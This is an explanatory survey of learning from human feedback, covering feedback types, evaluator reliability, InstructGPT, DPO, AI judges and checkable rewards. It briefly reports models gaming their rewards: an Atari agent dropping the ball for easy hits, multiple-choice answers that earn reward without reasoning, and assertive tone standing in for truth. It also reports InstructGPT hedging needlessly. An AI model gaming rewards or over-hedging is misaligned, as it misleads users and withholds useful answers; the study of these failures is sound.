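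$$\Pr(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

With two trajectories as the options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with an additional coefficient $\beta$. Other kinds of feedback have different options and groundings:

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either trajectory shown | That trajectory |
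| Demonstration | Any possible trajectory | That trajectory |
| Correction | Any change to the arm's position | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Off switch | Pressing it or not | Stopping there, or continuing as planned |
| Instruction | Any instruction in a given set | All trajectories that fit the words, with equal probability |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she had expected |

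For example, suppose someone switches off a robot that is about to drive through a vase to reach its goal. Stopping is worth 0. Continuing is worth −3 if she cares about the vase and +1 if she doesn't. With $\beta=1$, she would press the switch with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Pressing it therefore multiplies the odds that she cares about the vase by about 3.5. The algorithm can multiply such probabilities across different kinds of feedback and learn one reward from all of them.

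The last row of the table reflects evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expect. A trainer may give a clumsy step +1 when the learner is a beginner, but −1 a week later, when they expect more. Ratings on a scale are harder to fit into the formula. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the formula to six kinds of feedback, and grounds every possible rating of a trajectory in that same trajectory. All ratings would then be equally likely under the formula, so an algorithm needs another rule to connect the number to the reward.

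A larger risk is that the algorithm may be wrong about which options the person had. It assumes that someone giving a demonstration could have shown any path. If the arm was too heavy for her to lift above her shoulder, the algorithm will infer that she dislikes high paths. This risk is smaller with comparisons, because the person chooses between options shown on the screen.

Jeon and colleagues also suggest learning from which kind of feedback a person chooses to give. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, the situation was probably urgent. The algorithm can also choose which kind of feedback to request, by estimating how informative each kind would be and how much of the person's time it would take. In their tests, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

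### How reliable the person is

That order depends on the rationality coefficient $\beta$, which sets how consistently people choose the better option, as it did for the simulated teachers in *B-Pref*. At $\beta=0$, people choose at random. Many algorithms set $\beta$ to 1 for everyone and for every kind of feedback.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with different levels of rationality, $\beta$, in small grid worlds. Demonstrations were the most informative when the person was highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when the person was less rational. This was true even when $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of feedback.

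Suppose a robot can take 20 routes. Four lead to different rooms, and the other 16 lead nowhere useful. A person wants the robot in one of the four rooms, and each room is equally likely to be the one she wants. The route to that room is worth 1, and every other route is worth 0. She can demonstrate any route, or compare the routes to two of the rooms.

| $\beta$ | Chance of demonstrating the right route | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
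|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 2 | 28% | 0.27 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 89% | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

An unreliable person will usually demonstrate one of the 16 useless routes, which reveals nothing about the room she wants. A comparison leaves those routes out, but it covers only two of the four rooms. A reliable person can identify the right room among all four with a single demonstration.

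Overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. If a person chooses an option worth 2 less than the best one, the probability of that choice under her true reward is at most $e^{-2\beta}$. This limit is about 1 in 7 when $\beta=1$ and less than 1 in 20,000 when $\beta=5$. An algorithm that sets $\beta$ much too high will therefore almost rule out her true reward after one such mistake.

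Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by asking people to pursue a known reward and seeing how well they did. In their user study, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult with slippery controls. Using the estimated $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the algorithm also chose which kind of feedback to request.

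The study supports estimating reliability separately for each kind of feedback. The crossover between demonstrations and comparisons came from simulation, and the study doesn't test it on people. Estimating reliability also took 20 extra answers of each kind, and the model ignores the time and mental effort each answer requires.

### What each property of feedback asks of a person

A single coefficient doesn't show why one kind of feedback is harder to give than another. Kaufmann and colleagues describe feedback using six attributes, adapted from an earlier version of *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. The later version has nine dimensions and draws on 141 papers.

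| Attribute | Possible values | What it means for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items judged | One, two or more | With one item, she has to keep her standard consistent herself. Ranking many items takes more mental effort than comparing two. |
| Involvement | Watching, sharing control or producing behaviour | Watching is easiest. Producing behaviour requires being able to do the task. |
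| Granularity | Whole run, segment or single step | Long runs give context, while judging every step is tedious. |
| Abstraction | Behaviour or its features | "Too fast" can be harder to judge than "I prefer this one". |
| Explicitness | Deliberate or a by-product | A frown takes no extra work, but is harder to interpret. |
| Intent | Evaluating, instructing, describing or simply acting | People may behave differently when they are trying to teach. |

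Comparing two clips is therefore easy for the evaluator in most respects, since she only watches and has a second clip as a reference. A correction requires her to share control of the robot. An emergency stop takes one press, but Kaufmann and colleagues regard stops as too rare and uninformative to be used alone. They support most of these assessments of burden with reasons rather than measurements.

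### Fatigue, order and wording

In the 2017 formalism, the preference probability $\rho$ doesn't depend on how long the evaluator has been working, what she saw before or how the question is worded, so any effect they have looks like random noise. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* includes the evaluator's knowledge and exhaustion in its formal model.

Kaufmann and colleagues review psychological research, much of it on surveys and recommender systems, which suggests that people often form their preferences while answering questions. The order of the questions can matter because people learn the task, change their minds or put in less effort as they go. Earlier examples can also anchor later judgements. The beginning and end of a video may count for more than the middle. Describing the same outcome as a loss or a gain can change which option people choose.

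Collecting more answers doesn't correct a consistent bias. Suppose a new run and an old one are equally good, but 60% of the time the evaluator picks whichever she saw last. If the new run is always shown last, it will win about 600 of 1,000 comparisons. Chance alone would produce such a lead less than once in a billion times, so the algorithm will assign a probability near 1 to a difference that doesn't exist. Showing the runs in random order removes this bias, but it doesn't help if the evaluator gives too much weight to the last second of each video.

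The Atari experiments show the difference between random and systematic errors. The human evaluators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors at that rate to simulated answers, performance hardly changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Yet human answers also led to clearly worse play than simulated ones in Pong and Breakout. The evaluators in those two games had favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths that the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive.

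Adjusting $\beta$ only partly solves this problem. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, adjusting it helped when people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic. Fatigue might be easier to handle. If it lowers $\beta$ during a session, an algorithm could start with demonstrations and switch to comparisons as the person tires. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest adapting the kind of feedback in this way, but leave this to future research.

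### Is comparing trajectories easiest?

Wirth and colleagues ranked trajectory preferences only against preferences over actions and states. How trajectory preferences compare with other kinds of feedback depends on the feedback and the task.

Giving comparisons was physically much easier than guiding a robot arm by hand, but slower than flying the simulated lunar lander. The seven people in Ghosal and colleagues' study did much better at comparisons, but the researchers had designed the task so that they would. Even an easy demonstration can mislead because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine.

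The evidence on ratings is mixed. In the lunar lander study, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was easier than a comparison, but Christiano and colleagues found numeric scores less consistent than comparisons. Ratings and comparisons also aren't interchangeable. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which preferences inferred from ratings differed significantly from those inferred from rankings.

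Corrections and language have advantages when the task is complicated. The students in Jain and colleagues' study relied more on corrections as tasks became harder. Sumers and colleagues found that language was more effective than demonstrations for teaching complex concepts. Krening and Feigh's 2018 study compared feedback such as yes-or-no criticism and advice about actions, and Kaufmann and colleagues' survey cites it as evidence that the kind of feedback affects both performance and the person's satisfaction.

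Comparing trajectories is therefore a sensible default when the evaluator can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, though the evidence doesn't show that it is the easiest kind of feedback in general. An easy answer may also contain little information, so a designer needs to know the total effort required to train the robot. Jain and colleagues came close to measuring this by timing people until they were satisfied, but everyone could use both kinds of feedback, so the times don't show how much effort each kind would take alone. A direct test would have people train the same robot to the same standard with each kind separately.

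## Language models trained on ranked answers

Writing is another task that people judge more easily than they perform. Most people can say which of two poems they prefer, even though few could write a good one. Companies that build chatbots have therefore collected far more comparisons than robotics researchers usually do. But reading takes time, and quick readers can miss mistakes.

### One prompt, one answer

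In the 2017 framework's terms, the prompt is the state and the language model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Most methods treat the whole answer as one action that ends the run, so they need no transition model or discount factor. Researchers call such a one-step task a contextual bandit. The evaluator compares or ranks several answers to the same prompt, so the options always share a starting state. Exploration is undirected. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways.

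With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens, and each is a possible action. That is too many to train a classifier for each pair of actions, as preference-based policy iteration does, so the algorithm has to generalise from the few answers that people have read.

The one-step view ignores that people usually talk to a chatbot over several turns, as Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. An answer that wins a comparison may still take the conversation in a bad direction, which the evaluator never sees. Credit assignment also remains a problem. If an answer has ten sentences and one is false, the comparison doesn't show which sentence the evaluator objected to.

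### Ranking four to nine answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and worked in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
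2. Contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to earn more predicted reward on about 31,000 prompts, without further human answers.

In the ranking stage, a contractor ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers produces 6 comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the 33,000 prompts gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties. Ranking also requires less reading than comparing separate pairs. At 30 seconds per answer, nine answers take four and a half minutes to read, while the 72 answers in 36 separate pairs would take 36 minutes.

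The 36 comparisons carry less information than 36 independent ones would. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, and 19 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one ranking. The comparisons also overlap, because each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one data set, the reward model overfitted after a single pass: it fitted the training examples too closely and predicted new ones poorly. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together prevented this. It also reduced computation, because the network scored each answer only once.

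Before ranking the answers, the contractor rated each one from 1 to 7 and answered about ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. For nine answers, that is roughly 90 yes-or-no questions. Of the 19 contractors who filled in a survey, 18 found the work enjoyable and 6 found it repetitive.

The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group whose answers were not used in training agreed 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons, so readers can seldom tell from the data where people would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues stress that the model reflects the preferences of this small group, and of the researchers who wrote its instructions, rather than human values in general.

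The reward model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while the largest policy had 175 billion. Reward models trained on one group of contractors correctly predicted that group's preferences 72% of the time and other contractors' preferences 70% of the time. The models could predict a contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor could.

### A penalty for drifting away

As in the Atari games, a reward model can overrate behaviour unlike anything that people have judged. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from the model that had learned by imitation, here called $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Leaving aside an extra term that preserved GPT-3's other skills, the objective for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ is

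$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is not the rationality coefficient of the previous section.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 99.995% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. The weaker penalty is better if the scores are right, but much worse if the reward model ranks the answers the wrong way round. InstructGPT used $\beta=0.02$, with rewards on its own scale.

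Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. Learning by imitation took 4.9, and the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640. The two steps together used less than 2% of the computation of the original training, and contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3.

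### Removing the reward model again

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective can be solved without training a separate reward model. Their method, usually shortened to DPO, starts from the policy that maximises the objective above:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

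Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The formula is no use for computing $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

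$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained gives a log loss for each comparison in which the evaluator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

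Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The policy's own probabilities now replace the reward model. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.2 and answer B 0.4, and the evaluator prefers A. If training moves both to 0.3, A's probability has risen by half and B's has fallen by a quarter. With $\beta=1$, the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers A is then 0.67. With $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.52, and to reach 0.67 the ratio of A's probability to B's would have to grow to 1,024 times its starting value.

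DPO thus learns a policy directly from comparisons, as Wilson and colleagues did in 2012, but it needs no measure of distance between trajectories. It uses two networks, the policy and the starting model, and generates no answers during training. The last stage of InstructGPT also needed a reward model and a network that estimated future reward, and it generated 256,000 answers during training.

DPO's simplicity did not hurt its results in Rafailov and colleagues' tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In 58% of comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to those from PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT.

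### The counterpart for robots

Contrastive preference learning, by Hejna and colleagues, applies the same idea to multi-step behaviour, using the regret model of preferences. If the agent's objective also rewards varied behaviour, the advantage of an action (how it compares with acting optimally) equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward for variety. A segment's score is then a discounted sum of log probabilities, and the policy can learn from comparisons of these sums.

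Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the two in the other segment 0.4 and 0.5. With $\alpha=1$ and no discounting, the predicted probability that the evaluator chooses the preferred segment is $0.4/(0.4+0.2)=0.67$. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which segments have one step and start in the same state.

On simulated robot arm tasks with camera images, the new method took 10.2 hours to train and its networks had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for a method that learned a reward model first. The new method worked best when the data contained all of the more than 3 million possible comparisons among 2,500 segments. A program supplied these comparisons. A person could produce the same ranking by sorting, but would need at least 24,600 comparisons, or 27 hours at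 4 seconds each.

Results were mixed with 100 or 500 human answers. The method scored 109 on one hopping task, against 89 for the reward-model method, but 48 against 72 on one walking task. These tests used a separate preference model to extend the few human answers to the rest of the data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) has since built on the approach for control tasks.

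### Does skipping the reward model take more comparisons?

Training a separate reward model can require fewer comparisons than DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analysed a case in which answers have $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect the true reward. After $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that looks for a small set of relevant features can reduce it to about $(k\log d)/n$. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, the expressions are $1{,}000/n$ and $35/n$, so DPO would need almost 30 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constant factors. However, searching for the right set of features is computationally hard, and an easier method has a weaker guarantee.

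With unlimited data, training with a reward model does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy. DPO does at least as well if only the reward model is too limited. In practice, both networks are probably too limited, and Shi and colleagues find that neither method is better in general in that case.

A more practical weakness is that standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. In the earlier example, the loss falls further if A drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while B drops from 0.4 to 0.05. A, the preferred answer, is then half as likely as before, and 85% of the probability belongs to answers that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem when they collected all their comparisons at the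 start of training.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters and varied how often the current policy supplied new answers, to measure how much fresh answers help. They also tested GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The table shows the share of problems solved on a mathematics test and the win rate on open-ended instructions, as judged by a version of GPT-4.

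| Training | Source of the answers | Mathematics | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, offline | Starting model only | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, semi-online | Model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, online | Model updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Model updated every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Fresh answers made a large difference, but they didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. On mathematics, updating the generating model only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as any other setting. Infrequent updates make training easier to organise, because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than the choice between old and new answers. Most experiments used 8 graphics processors to generate answers and another 32 for training.

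An existing reward model scored the new open-ended answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair. Nobody judged the new answers by hand. DPO had made a reward model unnecessary, but this approach used one to supply labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round. In its tests, a separately trained preference model classified new pairs more accurately than the one implicit in a DPO policy.

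### What a judgement of text costs

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to rate the overall quality of two answers and £0.60 to check two answers for errors. The median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a pair of quality ratings took at most about 83 seconds. That is roughly twenty times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors took to compare two video clips. At this pace, reading 4 to 9 answers to each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts would take about 1,500 to 3,400 hours, not counting the extra questions.

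Spending time on a judgement doesn't guarantee that it is careful. Hosking and colleagues had language models answer the same kinds of request in different tones, from cautious to authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone | Answers marked false by crowdworkers | Answers marked false by the researchers |
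|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found the most in them, about twice as many as in the cautious answers. The researchers checked only around 60 answers per tone and were not strictly unbiased, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for these limitations alone to explain. Payment is a partial explanation. Each pair required seven kinds of check on two answers, and the typical worker spent less than three minutes on it, or about 12 seconds per check.

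Most readers make this error in the same direction, so a reward model trained on their judgements could learn to treat a confident tone as a sign of truth. Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and a factual error lowered them much less than a refusal to answer did. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

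Instructions can also affect how contractors judge answers. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. OpenAI also told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, but reversed these priorities for the final evaluation.

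### AI judges

A language model can also compare answers, and far more cheaply. At \$2 per million tokens, a comparison that takes 1,500 tokens would cost 0.3 cents, roughly a hundredth of what Hosking and colleagues paid a person per judgement. People still decide what counts as good. In constitutional AI, for example, which Anthropic published in 2022, people write the principles a model uses to judge whether answers are harmful.

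*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives people a larger role by having them label some of the pairs themselves. For each new pair, the system finds similar pairs with human labels and shows them to several strong language models as examples. Each model judges the new pair repeatedly, and the system shuffles the order of the two answers and combines the judgements. After each round, the researchers test the result on a separate set of human labels.

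Language models used as judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), models agreed with people close to or above 80% of the time, and 90% in the best case. Models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, more often than people agreed with one another. That consistency is useful only if the models are right, and models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

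Agreement rates also depend on how close the answers are in quality. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. When one set of summaries was clearly worse, both rates were between 85% and 87%, so a high rate may mean only that the pairs were easy to judge.

Small changes to the question GPT-4 is asked can reverse a result. When the researchers asked only which summary was better, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. People chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did, and the longer question partly corrected for this. The choice of judge also matters. In Lanchantin and colleagues' study, online DPO's win rate fell from 83% to 60% when the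 newer GPT-4o judged the answers, although offline DPO remained far behind with either judge.

### 500 labels instead of 50,000

People can also label a small sample and have a model label the rest. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) does this with a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict which answer people would prefer. The method used 500 original labels, while the comparison model was trained on 50,000. At £0.30 per label, the cost would fall from £15,000 to £150.

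In a small test with human judges, the result depended on the training algorithm. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the model trained on the probe's labels beat the one trained on the original labels. With DPO it did worse than that model, though clearly better than one trained on random labels. The study attributes this to DPO's greater sensitivity to wrong labels. Labels that take less human effort may therefore need an algorithm that tolerates errors better, and the number of labels saved doesn't reflect this.

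### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, laboratories can often avoid deciding whom to trust. If a problem has a known answer, a program can check whether the model reached it. Lanchantin and colleagues describe such checks as the usual choice for these tasks, with reward models trained on human preferences used for open-ended ones. The checker has to treat 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, but it takes no human time once the reference answers exist.

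GRPO uses the result of the check directly as a reward of 1 or 0. DPO needs comparisons, so the program pairs a random correct answer with a random wrong one. Problems that the model always or never solves give no such pair, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO either, because no answer is better than average. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, this ruled out roughly half of the mathematics samples in each batch. This wastes only computing time, whereas a person would have had to read the answers before finding out that they were equally good or bad.

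Training on both kinds of feedback in a single run, with checked answers to mathematics problems and reward-model scores, gave better average results than training on either alone. It also gave better open-ended answers than training only on open-ended prompts.

Recent work has also returned to comparing longer behaviour. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents that research a question over many steps. Generating fresh runs throughout training is expensive for these agents, so the method instead runs a model several times on each task, scores the runs, and pairs the two best with the two worst. This produced about 21,000 comparisons of whole trajectories for DPO without requiring people to compare research reports.

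Checking answers by program also has limits. Lanchantin and colleagues removed problems that ask for a proof, because comparing final answers cannot verify one. They removed multiple-choice questions too, because a model can pick the right option without useful reasoning and still earn the full reward.
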